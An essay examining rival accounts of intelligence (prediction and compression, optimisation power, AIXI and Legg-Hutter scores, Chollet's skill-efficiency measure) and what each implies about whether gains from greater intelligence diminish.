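Real predictors are also only approximately right. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose average loss over all possible worlds is slightly above the ideal. In a world of complexity *K*, its additional squared error can be as large as that excess multiplied by roughly 2^*K*. With an excess of 0.01 bits and a 20-bit world, that is on the order of 10,000. Such a world makes up only about a millionth of the training mix, so even terrible predictions there hardly affect the average. Li and Teng think this helps explain why models can do very well on benchmarks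 but badly in rare situations. If so, much of the room for improvement may be in complicated and unusual cases that ordinary tests barely cover.

Sometimes only part of the data follows a pattern. For example, every second bit might repeat the one before it, while the rest are arbitrary. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that for some such patterns, the error probabilities shrink towards zero but their sum is infinite. The sum of their squares is finite, but its upper limit grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program.

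Finally, the world or the set of tasks may change. One can treat a changing world as a single longer process, but then *K* and the bound both grow. If a new and unrelated 1,000-bit process appeared every day, the bound would rise by 347 a day, and a faster learner could gain from learning each one. New diseases and competitors are closer to this case than to a single fixed sequence.

### Compression progress

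Solomonoff's predictor takes whatever data arrive, while Schmidhuber's theory gives an agent a reason to look for particular data. Schmidhuber defines how interesting data are to an observer by how fast the observer is learning to compress them. His agent stores everything it observes and keeps trying to improve its compressor. It gets a reward for every bit an improvement saves on the stored record, and chooses actions it expects to bring more reward.

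This agent would soon leave a dark room, where it can already predict everything. It would also lose interest in a screen of white noise, where it has nothing to learn. Data are interesting only while they contain regularities that the agent can learn but hasn't yet. Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large improvement in compression, such as the one from the law of gravity.

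On this theory, an agent that has exhausted the patterns in one subject gets bored and moves to another. A radiologist with few new signs left to learn, for example, could start work on blood tests. Returns can therefore diminish within every subject without diminishing overall, as long as there are new subjects whose patterns the agent can learn with reasonable effort.

But the number of bits saved is a poor guide to practical value. A regularity in the scanner's background noise might save thousands of bits across an archive of scans, while the faint sign of an early tumour saves only a few. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses a similar example to separate prediction from decision. A patient has a 10% chance of cancer, and missing a cancer does 100 times as much harm as treating a healthy patient. If we set these harms at 1 and 0.01, acting on the likelier answer,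 "no cancer", has an expected harm of 0.1, compared with 0.009 for treating the patient. The decision depends on both the prediction and the doctor's goals.

### Correlation and intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has long argued that patterns in observed data are not enough to determine what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose a hospital's records show that 80 of 100 patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 50 of 100 who did not take it. The drug may work, or it may do nothing and doctors may have given it mostly to patients with mild cases. The records would show the same recovery numbers if 90% of mild cases and 40% of severe ones recovered with or without the drug, and 80 of the treated patients but only 20 of the untreated ones had mild cases.

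If the records don't include severity, both explanations predict and compress them equally well, so no amount of skill at compressing them can show which is right. But the first explanation implies that 80% of patients would recover if the hospital gave everyone the drug, and the second implies that 65% would.

One reply is that the results of interventions are data too. If the drug does nothing and the hospital assigns it at random, the mistaken explanation adds about 0.08 bits of surprise per patient compared with the correct one. After about 130 patients, the evidence favours the correct explanation by roughly a thousand to one. A compressor that includes experiments in its data will therefore learn about causes. Schmidhuber's agent does this, because its stored record includes its own actions. A model trained on text can also learn from experiments people have described.

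But someone has to choose the experiments, and copying experts isn't enough. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics after seeing a laboratory result that the records omit. A model trained on those records learns that patients on antibiotics usually have infections. If it then prescribes antibiotics itself, it may treat its own prescription as evidence of an infection. Genewein and colleagues' review calls such mistakes causal delusions. It proposes training in which the model acts and sees the consequences. It also discusses a version of Solomonoff induction in which an agent's own actions do not count as evidence about the world. Nobody had tested that version in practice when the review appeared in May 2026.

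The same review gives examples of a gap between knowing and doing. Gato, a DeepMind network trained to imitate experts on more than 600 tasks, could not exceed the experts. Later language models could explain how to play noughts and crosses perfectly but failed to play it well, and more demonstrations often didn't help. In early 2026 the authors still considered performance on such interactive tasks brittle. But *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, reports that by later that year AI had translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Programming suits such systems because they can run the code and see what happens.

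Pearl's point therefore refutes the claim that intelligence is finding patterns in whatever data one is given, but not the broader claim that it is finding patterns in data one has helped to create. The broader claim, however, already includes choosing actions, which AIXI, a theoretical agent built on Solomonoff's predictor, does in a separate planning step.

### Where concepts come from

Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, object that prediction and compression rely on concepts that neither can supply. Finding a regularity in how apples fall, for example, requires the idea of an object. They also argue that scientific revolutions create new frameworks rather than merely refine old predictions. One of their examples is a child who thinks pouring water into a taller glass makes more of it. In their view, she needs a new concept, the conservation of volume, which more observations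 alone won't provide.

Schmidhuber answers that concepts are by-products of compression. The sun rises every day, so an efficient compressor will create an internal symbol for daylight instead of storing each morning separately. The child's new concept is similar, because one fixed volume replaces a separate estimate for every glass. In an experiment that supports this idea, a network trained only on sequences of moves from the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) applies the idea to Chollet's reasoning puzzles by using a network with no earlier training to compress the puzzles themselves.

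A more abstract answer comes from Solomonoff's theory, in which every computable concept is already part of some program, so the predictor only has to give the right programs more weight. But the starting weights depend on the programming language. If translating between two languages takes 500 bits, the error bound for a 1,000-bit process could rise from 347 to about 520. That increase is unimportant over a billion predictions but may matter a lot for a learner with a few hundred examples.

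The objection is more convincing as a point about search. Copernicus's system still needed circles upon circles, and its predictions were not clearly better than Ptolemy's. The big improvement came more than sixty years later, when Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses. A learner that accepted only ideas that immediately improved compression might have rejected Copernicus and never reached Kepler. So compression can explain why one concept is better than another once somebody has thought of both, but it helps much less in finding the better one.

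### Surface patterns and deeper ones

Another objection is that the patterns language models find are superficial. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes this objection and concludes that self-improving AI is not near unless systems learn to build symbolic models.

Several earlier experiments support the objection. In one, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict sequences of 256 steps as well as an exact Bayesian method. When researchers extended the sequences to 1,024 steps, the exact method still worked, but the transformers failed badly. They had learned something that matched the exact method only within the range of their training. Another study found that leading language models systematically break a rule of consistent belief updating. Under this rule, someone who estimates that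 a coin lands heads 70% of the time should not expect that estimate to drift just because he imagines more tosses.

These results show that the models are imperfect Bayesian learners, not that they learn only surface patterns. In work covered by Genewein and colleagues' review, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer to predict a strong chess program's evaluations of 530 million positions. Without searching ahead, it solved 95% of a set of chess puzzles that had not appeared in its training, so it had learned much more than a list of positions. It remained weaker than the program it imitated, which suggests that it had not learned the program's full method.

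The AI results of 2026 are harder to reconcile with the objection. They include a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a previously open problem about quantum speed-ups. Text that merely resembled a proof would have failed the check, and the system could not have copied a proof that nobody had written.

Passing a check does not always show understanding, however. Achille and Soatto point out that a system with enough computing power could solve any checkable problem by trying every answer, without learning anything. They would therefore judge intelligence by success per unit of time or computing. Trying every answer cannot plausibly produce a long proof, because there are 2^1000 possible strings of just 1,000 bits. To find a valid proof, a system must have learned enough about mathematics to rule out nearly all the possible strings.

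The systems behind such results do more than predict text. Developers also train leading models by trial and error and let them search for answers and test them. Their success is strong evidence that AI does more than match surface patterns, but much weaker evidence that prediction alone is enough for intelligence.

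## Intelligence as optimisation power

On the rival view, a mind is intelligent to the extent that it steers events towards its goals. Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure this in two 2008 essays, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. He defines a system's optimisation power as how small a target it hits in the space of possible outcomes, measured in bits. This measure lets us ask how much an extra bit of steering is worth, and whether steering is anything more than finding patterns and acting on them.

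### From a ranking to a number

The calculation has four steps.

1. List the possible outcomes, or give them weights if there are too many to list.
2. Rank them by the system's own preferences.
3. Find the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved.
4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share.

Suppose a hospital manager has to choose among 1,024 staff rotas. If she picks the best one, only one rota in 1,024 is at least as good, so she scores 10 bits. If 32 rotas, including hers, are at least as good as hers, she scores 5. A one-in-a-million result scores about 20. A manager who picks a rota at random still has one chance in 1,024 of scoring 10, so a single good result is weak evidence of ability.

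Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a car. A few would be faster or safer than the Corolla, so its designers did not find the best one, but they still found one of an extremely small fraction that work as well as it does.

To use the measure, an observer has to know what the system prefers. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that almost any behaviour can pass for successful optimisation of some preferences. For example, if some mind wanted the exact sequence that thirty coin tosses produced, the tosses would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky replies that a claim about preferences must shorten the description of what happens. In this sense, a mind's goals are a pattern in its behaviour. Specifying a wish for the exact coin sequence takes 30 bits, so it does not shorten the description. "Deep Blue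 wants to win at chess" is short, and it lets someone predict the results of many games even if they cannot predict a single move.

### Efficient, and in many domains

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", rather than as raw bits of optimisation power. Deep Blue falls short on breadth because it can only play chess. To measure efficiency, he suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* also gives the option of dividing by the amount of optimisation that went into building the system. Natural selection made butterflies, which no engineer can yet build, but it needed millions of species and an enormous amount of time. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards because engineers need far fewer resources for what they make.

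Some such correction is necessary. Critics in the discussions of both essays noted that if resources don't count, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option and keeps the best. One defence is that the score belongs to a whole system in a real situation, including its hardware and its deadline. On this view, a search that would take a billion years scores zero because it achieves nothing before the deadline.

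Simple division is still a crude correction. Suppose one program reaches a 40-bit result with a trillion calculations and another reaches an 80-bit result with two trillion. Both achieve the same number of bits per calculation, but blind search would need about a trillion times as many tries to reach the 80-bit result as the 40-bit one, so the second program has probably done something much cleverer.

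### Which outcomes to count

The score also depends on how the observer counts outcomes. A 20-bit combination lock has 2^20 possible codes, or about a million. A burglar who enters the right code scores 20 bits if the outcomes are codes, but one bit if the outcomes are "open" and "closed" with equal weight.

Yudkowsky's answer is to weight outcomes by how likely they would be if nothing were optimising. A random code opens the safe about once in a million tries, so the measure again gives 20 bits. This is harder for a car, because nobody knows how likely a Corolla would be without designers. Comparisons between two cars are more reliable. If we count only working vehicles instead of all arrangements of atoms, every car loses the same number of bits, so the gap between any two stays the same. The gap changes only if we change the relative weights of the vehicles. Yudkowsky accepts that exact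 scores can't be calculated for most real problems and treats the measure as an ideal that practical tests can approximate.

### Wealth, authority and cleverness

Hanson also asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) likewise argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Yet powerful people mostly owe their position to authority and trust, which get many others to work with them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although having many people like him helped make Britain an empire.

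Counting authority as a resource answers part of this. Stalin achieved a great deal by using a state, so the fair comparison is with what other people would have done with the same state. In practice it is hard to separate authority from intelligence, because some people acquire authority through skill. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay described wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone benefits from its engineers' work.

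Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. A commenter replied that an AI could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Both could be right, since those copies might well form a firm. But Patel's point weakens any argument that superhuman problem-solving leads directly to control over events. A machine may need people's trust before it can use what it knows, and good predictions alone don't guarantee their trust.

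### Extra bits and extra value

A rare result can be only slightly better than a common one. *How to measure optimisation power*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human solution but only slightly better. It argues that such an AI is nothing to fear. A commenter replied that this is a strength of the measure, because a huge search for a tiny improvement shows that there is little left to gain in that direction.

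Another contributor to that discussion gave an example of such a plateau. Suppose half of all options are worth at least 99% of the maximum and, to complete the example, the other half are worth nothing. One bit then gets at least 99% of the maximum value, and another hundred bits can add at most 1%. The combination lock is the opposite case. Each bit of information about the code halves the number of codes left and so doubles the chance of opening the safe with one try.

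| Bits | Plateau: share of the maximum | Lock: chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | possibly nothing | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 1 | at least 99% | 1 in 524,288 |
| 10 | at least 99% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 19 | at least 99% | 1 in 2 |
| 20 | at least 99% | certain |

Learning the last bit of the code adds 50 percentage points to the burglar's chance of guessing it, as much as all the earlier bits together. Someone who watched the burglar go from knowing 5 bits to knowing 15 would have seen almost no practical benefit and might have concluded that more information was useless.

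Many tasks probably lie between these extremes, and the returns then depend on how the values of the options are spread. Suppose the quality of possible drug designs follows a bell curve. A 10-bit design is about 3.1 standard deviations better than average, a 20-bit design about 4.8, and a 30-bit design about 6.0. Each extra ten bits adds less than the previous ten, but always adds something. Suppose instead that each time the value doubles, only a quarter as many designs are at least that good. Two more bits then double the value, however many bits the designer already has, so each extra bit adds more value than the one before.

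Diminishing returns are therefore not a general property of optimisation. Someone who thinks superhuman steering would add little has to show that the important tasks are like the plateau, or that humans have already gained nearly all the bits a task allows. Bits may also become harder to gain. With blind trial and error, each extra bit doubles the expected number of tries, so the return per try can fall even where the return per bit is rising.

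### A score over all computable worlds

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoid counting outcomes by asking how much reward an agent would earn in many different environments. An environment is a program that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, give the measure with general weights. With the usual weights, which favour simple environments, it is

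*Υ(π)* = Σ 2^(−*K*(*ν*)) × *V*(*π*, *ν*)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action after any possible history. The sum runs over all computable environments *ν*. *K*(*ν*) is the length of the shortest program for *ν*, and *V* is the agent's expected reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards usually counting for less.

If there are only two environments, with complexities of 10 and 12 bits, their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, so the simpler one counts four times as much. An agent that earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one scores 3.7/4,096. An agent that earns 0.5 and 1.0 respectively scores only 3.0/4,096, although its unweighted average is higher. Great skill in a complex environment may therefore add little to the total, even if that is the environment we live in.

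The LessWrong Wiki connects this measure with Yudkowsky's definition, and both count an agent as more intelligent if it can succeed in a wider range of environments. All agents also face the same environments, so none scores higher because it started with a fortune or control of a state. But the formula does not account for computing time, so an agent that thinks for a billion years per move could get a perfect score.

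### AIXI

AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with planning and, by construction, has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. At every step, it does the following.

1. It updates its weights for all computable environments in light of everything it has seen and done.
2. It considers every possible sequence of its own actions and the environment's responses, up to some horizon.
3. Working back from the end, it averages over the responses, because it cannot choose them, and takes the maximum over its own actions, because it can.
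4. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, observes the response, and starts again.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI plans using this alternation. To see what it adds to prediction, suppose a standard drug cures half of all patients. A new drug cures either everyone or no one, and there is a 40% chance that it cures everyone. A doctor with one patient should use the standard drug. If she has ten patients to treat in turn, she should try the new drug on the first. If it works, she gives it to everybody, and if it fails, she uses the standard drug for the other nine. She can expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 6.7 cures, compared with 5 from the standard drug alone. Her prediction about the new drug is the same whether she has one patient or ten, but her best plan is different. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because its planning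 already leads it to explore whenever the expected benefit of the information exceeds the reward it gives up to get it.

AIXI requires an enormous search. With ten possible actions, ten possible responses and a horizon of ten steps, there are 10^20 sequences to consider. No computer can run AIXI itself, because it relies on Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable. Exact Legg–Hutter scores are uncomputable too. Defenders see this as acceptable in an ideal. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls AIXI a gold standard for practical programs to aim at, and Genewein and colleagues note that some computable algorithms approach it from below as they get more computing power. However, the brute-force versions of these algorithms need very rapid growth in computing power to produce steady gains in intelligence. This is a form of diminishing returns caused by the amount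 of computation the search requires, and it is unrelated to the human level.

A more serious objection concerns the choice of programming language. For prediction, a poor choice raises the limit on total error by a fixed amount, but it can do much more harm to an agent that acts. Suppose the agent's language makes it very simple to describe a world in which any departure from routine ends all reward for ever. The agent may then never depart from routine, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its belief. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) notes that accurate prediction in situations an agent has visited does not establish the value of actions it has not tried, and that the choice of starting weights can substantially change its behaviour.

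Genewein and colleagues suggest training systems on as much interesting data as possible, so that their starting assumptions suit our world. This makes the score more relevant but less universal.

An ideal predictor loses only a limited amount while it learns, but exploring more does not give an agent a similar guarantee. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a theorem that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, is guaranteed in every environment to eventually keep its shortfall from the best possible behaviour below a quarter of the maximum reward. Agents that explore enough to get such guarantees are certain to die, as Catt and colleagues mention, because sooner or later they try something fatal. They still meet the guarantee only because it compares them with the best anyone could do from their present position, and after a fatal mistake nobody could do better.

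### No free lunch

The case for reducing steering to pattern-finding starts with the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s. If each box in a row either contains a prize or is empty, and every arrangement of prizes is equally likely, a searcher who has opened 50 boxes has learned nothing about the 51st. For every arrangement in which that box contains a prize, there is an otherwise identical one in which it is empty. All search methods that never open the same box twice therefore do equally well on average, including opening boxes at random.

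A search method can beat chance only if some arrangements are more likely than others and the method suits the likely ones. If prizes tend to cluster, for example, looking next to the last prize works better than looking at random. Reliable optimisation therefore depends on some regularity. Similarly, a burglar who opens a safe in three tries must have known something about the code, the lock or the owner.

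Yudkowsky adds a counterpart to the theorem. Even in an orderly universe, optimisation would be just as futile for a mind whose preferences had no order, since nothing it learned about one outcome would help it find others it liked.

The theorems support premise 1 but give little support to the rest of the argument. They apply to the average over all conceivable problems, most of which are pure noise, and the real world is nothing like that average. They don't show how many regularities the world has or how many of them humans already use. They also measure search only by the number of boxes opened, which leaves out the time spent thinking about which one to open next.

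### Moving the planning into the predictor

A stronger argument for the reduction comes from agents that don't use AIXI's search. Catt and colleagues describe one, Self-AIXI, which predicts its own behaviour as well as the environment's. For each action available now, it estimates the reward that would follow if it then behaved as it predicts it will, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. That choice becomes part of the history it learns from, so it predicts slightly better behaviour from itself and uses that prediction in its next estimates. The agent searches only one step ahead, and many small improvements replace a long plan.

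*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning also works this way, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. In small experiments, Catt and colleagues compared practical approximations of the two agents. The self-predicting one did better in three environments and equally well in two.

Catt and colleagues also offered a proof that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's. The proof relies on an assumption about how the agent's errors behave away from its usual course of action, which they thought plausible but did not prove. Kim and Lee call the proof's assumptions unjustified. They repaired the result by having the agent occasionally take a random action, so that with enough time its reward gets arbitrarily close to the best possible.

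They went further with an agent called AIQI, which doesn't model the environment at all. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. AIQI also ends up close to the best possible reward if its hypotheses include the true pattern of its own future rewards.

These results show that an ideal learner can get by without looking many steps ahead, but not that prediction alone is enough. Both agents still choose the action with the best forecast, and the proofs depend on random exploration, which is a way of acting. The proofs also put no useful limit on how long the learning takes. And planning may still happen inside the predictor. If Self-AIXI's model of itself covers all computable policies, as Catt and colleagues note, it is powerful enough to represent the evaluation and improvement of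 its own behaviour.

AIQI has another weakness that planning avoids. If it learns from somebody else's record, it values each action by how things turned out for that person. A chess student who studied only a beginner's games might conclude that a strong opening loses, because the beginner always wasted the advantage. A planner can work out how the opening would go with better moves afterwards, even if nobody has ever played them.

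### Chess: a page of rules

Chess is a difficult case for the view that intelligence is pattern-finding. The rules fit on a page, and a short program that used them to search every line of play would find the best move in every position. The shortest description of perfect chess is therefore tiny, and anyone who knows the rules already has it. If intelligence were only finding the shortest description, a beginner who had just learned the rules would have nothing left to find.

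The beginner lacks computation. By common estimates, there are more than 10^44 legal positions. A machine that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to examine them all.

Defenders of the reduction can answer that real players don't search like this. Genewein and colleagues themselves observe that brute-force search fails in chess and nearly every other domain beyond toy problems. Progress came from better ways to guide the search, such as estimates of how good a position is. These are patterns, and a player who knows that a certain pawn structure usually loses can skip millions of lines.

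This answer is right about how good players save time, but it changes the meaning of "pattern". The useful patterns in chess follow from the rules, but a player has to work them out, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. There may be vastly more of them than any player has found, and better players keep finding more without any new facts about the game. Premise 1 still holds if finding patterns includes this computation, but it then gives no reason to think the stock of patterns is small. Sosin's remark that reasoning produces no new facts is true of chess, but it puts no practical limit on how well anyone can play.

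### Easy to check, hard to find

Many problems outside games are like this. As Axios points out, filling in a Sudoku can be painstaking, while checking a completed one takes seconds. The clues already determine the answer, so the solver needs no more data. Scheduling aircraft and searching for new drugs can be similar, at least when there is a reliable way to test a candidate.

A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* objected to Yudkowsky's measure by comparing two problems. The first is to find a number that gives the right total when added to another, which is trivial, and the second is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions, which can be extremely hard. If both are set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success, a pocket calculator that solves the first scores as many bits as a supercomputer that solves the second. Yudkowsky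 answers objections of this kind by saying that the first problem looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it. He would measure how impressive a solution is separately, by asking how hard it was to find the method. That is reasonable, but optimisation power then measures what a system achieved and is a poor guide to how much intelligence the achievement required.

It is often hard to tell in advance whether a shortcut exists. For about 25 years, many computer scientists relied on the exponential time hypothesis. It holds that the worst-case time needed to solve a standard logic problem, in which each condition involves at most three variables, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*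 reports that OpenAI's model found a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential, although it still grows too fast to settle whether P = NP. OpenAI verified the proof a day later with Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. Hundreds of studies had used the hypothesis, although nobody had proved that a faster method was impossible.

In other cases there is provably no such shortcut. The determinant and the permanent are two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. At any size, the two formulas differ only in their signs. For 13 rows, each has more than six billion terms, but a well-known method finds the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes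 a proof by an Anthropic model, published in November 2026, that nothing comparable exists for the permanent. Any method that uses only additions and multiplications must take a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. No amount of intelligence could therefore find a method of this kind that avoids that growth.

A new shortcut is not necessarily useful in practice. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the exponential time hypothesis, called its refutation a theoretical result that opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing in an enormous variety of situations. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone.

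## Intelligence as an efficiency with an upper limit

Optimisation power measures what a system achieves, whatever help or practice it had. Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence has to take the help and practice into account. Developers can produce almost any level of skill at a known task, either by writing their own knowledge into the program or by giving it unlimited training data. His extreme example is a program that uses a table of good moves for a vast number of situations in a video game and, in a new situation, looks up the most similar one. With enough entries it could beat every human player, but it would be no better prepared for a different game. By contrast, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that she could also use to learn other things.

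### Skill for a given amount of information

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Without some technical detail, his formula is

*intelligence* = average over tasks of [*value* × *skill* × *generalisation difficulty* / (*priors* + *experience*)]

The value of a task is how much the evaluator cares about it, and skill is the level the learner reaches. The other three terms are measured relative to the information in the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of that information the learner has at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the learner receives in training, as a share of the same total. Generalisation difficulty is the share that would still be missing given both the learner's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles all the training examples.

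Suppose the shortest program for a task is 1,000 bits long, and two learners start with 200 of those bits. The first learns every relevant bit the first time she sees it, so she needs another 800, and her priors and experience, divided by the program's length, come to (200 + 800)/1,000 = 1. The second has to see each bit three times to learn it. Chollet counts all three exposures, because the information was still new to this learner each time, so the total is (200 + 2,400)/1,000 = 2.6. If both reach the same skill, the first learner is 2.6 times as intelligent on this task.

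The generalisation term separates Chollet's view from the idea that intelligence is the compression of past data. Suppose a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly. Chollet concludes that a learner must keep details that look useless given past data, because they may matter later. This is a good argument against keeping only the shortest rule, but a weaker one against Solomonoff's predictor, which keeps every program that fits the data.

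### From a ratio to a ceiling

In the March 2026 posts that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet argues that a ratio of this kind cannot grow forever. He compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement is marginal. For example, the slower of the two learners could improve by a factor of 2.6, but the faster one cannot improve because it already extracts all the information in the data.

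Chollet also claims that smart people are already near the maximum and that tools can supply most of a machine's other advantages. Together, his claims support the same conclusion as premise 3, but for a different reason. Premise 3 is about how many useful patterns people have already found, while Chollet's claim is about how well they learn. Both could be true, but someone could also accept Chollet's claim and reject premise 3, holding that humans are superb learners who have so far looked at very little.

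### Whether there is a maximum

Few people in this debate deny that learning efficiency has a maximum. Chollet's measure of experience assumes one, since it counts what an optimally intelligent system could have learned from the data. Genewein and colleagues expect AI to go well beyond human intelligence, but they also include a maximum data efficiency among the limits on any mind, and they characterise it with AIXI. It is harder to say which tasks the maximum refers to.

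*A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) is Yudkowsky's answer to an essay in which Chollet called an intelligence explosion impossible. Yudkowsky compares several ways to predict a coin that may be biased. One always gives heads a probability of 73%. Another, Laplace's rule, gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails.

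If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the fixed guess is the best possible, but Laplace's rule is almost as good. Over 200 tosses, its total surprise is only about 3 bits above the roughly 168 bits that no predictor could avoid. But if the sequence alternates between heads and tails, Laplace's rule keeps giving each side about 50%. It loses about one bit per toss for as long as the sequence runs, while a person soon sees the pattern. So a learner can be very close to the maximum on one kind of sequence and hopeless on another, and testing it on any number of biased coins would not reveal the weakness.

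Towell thinks human intelligence is like this. He agrees that people are close to the maximum, but only for the kinds of problem their ancestors faced, which involved a handful of people, landmarks or steps at a time. He bases this on the no-free-lunch theorem, which is weak support because the theorem averages over every conceivable problem. Yudkowsky uses the coins to make the opposite point about generality. Laplace's rule can learn any bias, yet it does only about 3 bits worse than the fixed guess when the coin's bias exactly matches that guess. A learner much more general than a person might likewise do only slightly worse on the tasks that people do best.

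Yudkowsky also warns against assuming that any limit must be low. He notes that a supernova is not infinitely hot, but a fireproof suit will not help anyone survive it.

### How near people are

Chollet's own 2019 paper has some of the best evidence that people are far from the maximum on many tasks. When people see a map with a few towns and look for the shortest round trip, they quickly find one that is close to the best. When they look for the longest trip instead, they do worse than a very crude rule of always going to the farthest town left. People also struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers, plan more than a few years ahead and fit shapes together in four dimensions. At the time, Chollet saw no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper bound.

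His 2026 posts are consistent with this if the maximum refers only to tasks that come naturally to people. But then the ceiling argument leaves open how much a machine could gain on all other tasks.

Towell takes hunches as another sign that intelligence has room to improve. An experienced mechanic may sense that an engine is about to fail without being able to explain why. Towell thinks the mechanic's brain has detected a pattern too complex to fit into working memory, so the pattern reaches awareness only as a feeling. This explanation is speculative, and a mechanic who acts on a good hunch has already made use of the pattern.

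Chollet argued in an earlier essay that if brains were the main constraint on solving problems, people with exceptionally high IQs would have extraordinary power over the world, and they do not. Yudkowsky answers that all human brains have nearly the same design. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities are therefore common to nearly everyone, and the range between people is a poor guide to what is possible, just as the inability of even the cleverest chimpanzee to build a rocket was not evidence that no primate could.

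### What evolution can tell us

The step from chimpanzees to humans is the only known case in which general intelligence rose enough to transform what a species could do. Yudkowsky (2013) uses it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as evidence against steeply diminishing returns. If each gain in ability had required exponentially more natural selection, the later gains should have taken far longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

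In his 2017 reply, Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest, and a baby's large head makes birth dangerous. Natural selection should therefore enlarge the brain only while the benefit of additional brain outweighs the added energy use and danger at birth. Over the last few million years, brains in the human line roughly tripled, from about 450 cubic centimetres to about 1,350. Yudkowsky concludes that the benefit of additional brain was rising during this time, presumably because better mental "software" made more use of it.

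A contributor to Astral Codex Ten reaches a similar conclusion from anatomy. A few million years is too short for evolution to have invented an entirely new kind of thinking, and human brains don't seem to have a new lobe for one. If so, humans got most of their advantage over chimpanzees by having more of the same tissue.

Brains in the human lineage stopped getting bigger long before farming began. If the birth canal and the food supply stopped them, the limit applies to primates, not to machines. A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre can draw many millions. But brains would also have stopped getting bigger if extra tissue had become less useful, and we can't tell from brain size alone which happened.

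There are other reasons for caution. Large brains may have become easier to sustain while brains were growing, for example when people began to cook, so brains could have kept growing even if the benefits were shrinking. The benefit may also have come mostly from outwitting rivals. Selection would then have kept favouring larger brains as the rivals' brains grew too, even if the species became little better at solving problems.

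More fundamentally, the time evolution took is a poor measure of how hard the task would be for engineers. Yudkowsky himself points out that natural selection never produced wheels or steel bones, because no series of small, useful changes leads to them, yet engineers make both wheels and steel easily. Some improvements to minds may likewise be easier for engineers than for evolution, while others may be much harder. There is also a selection effect, since only a species that had already become intelligent could ask how hard it was.

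Another evolutionary argument, which does not depend on trade-offs, is that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could build a civilisation. People 20,000 years ago had much the same mental abilities as people today, and farming, writing and spacecraft all followed in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Civilisation therefore began almost as soon as a species was capable of it. The argument is a good reason to doubt that humans are at the maximum, but it does not show how much more intelligent a species could be. *Homo sapiens* also lived for well over 200,000 years before farming, so something other than intelligence must have affected the timing.

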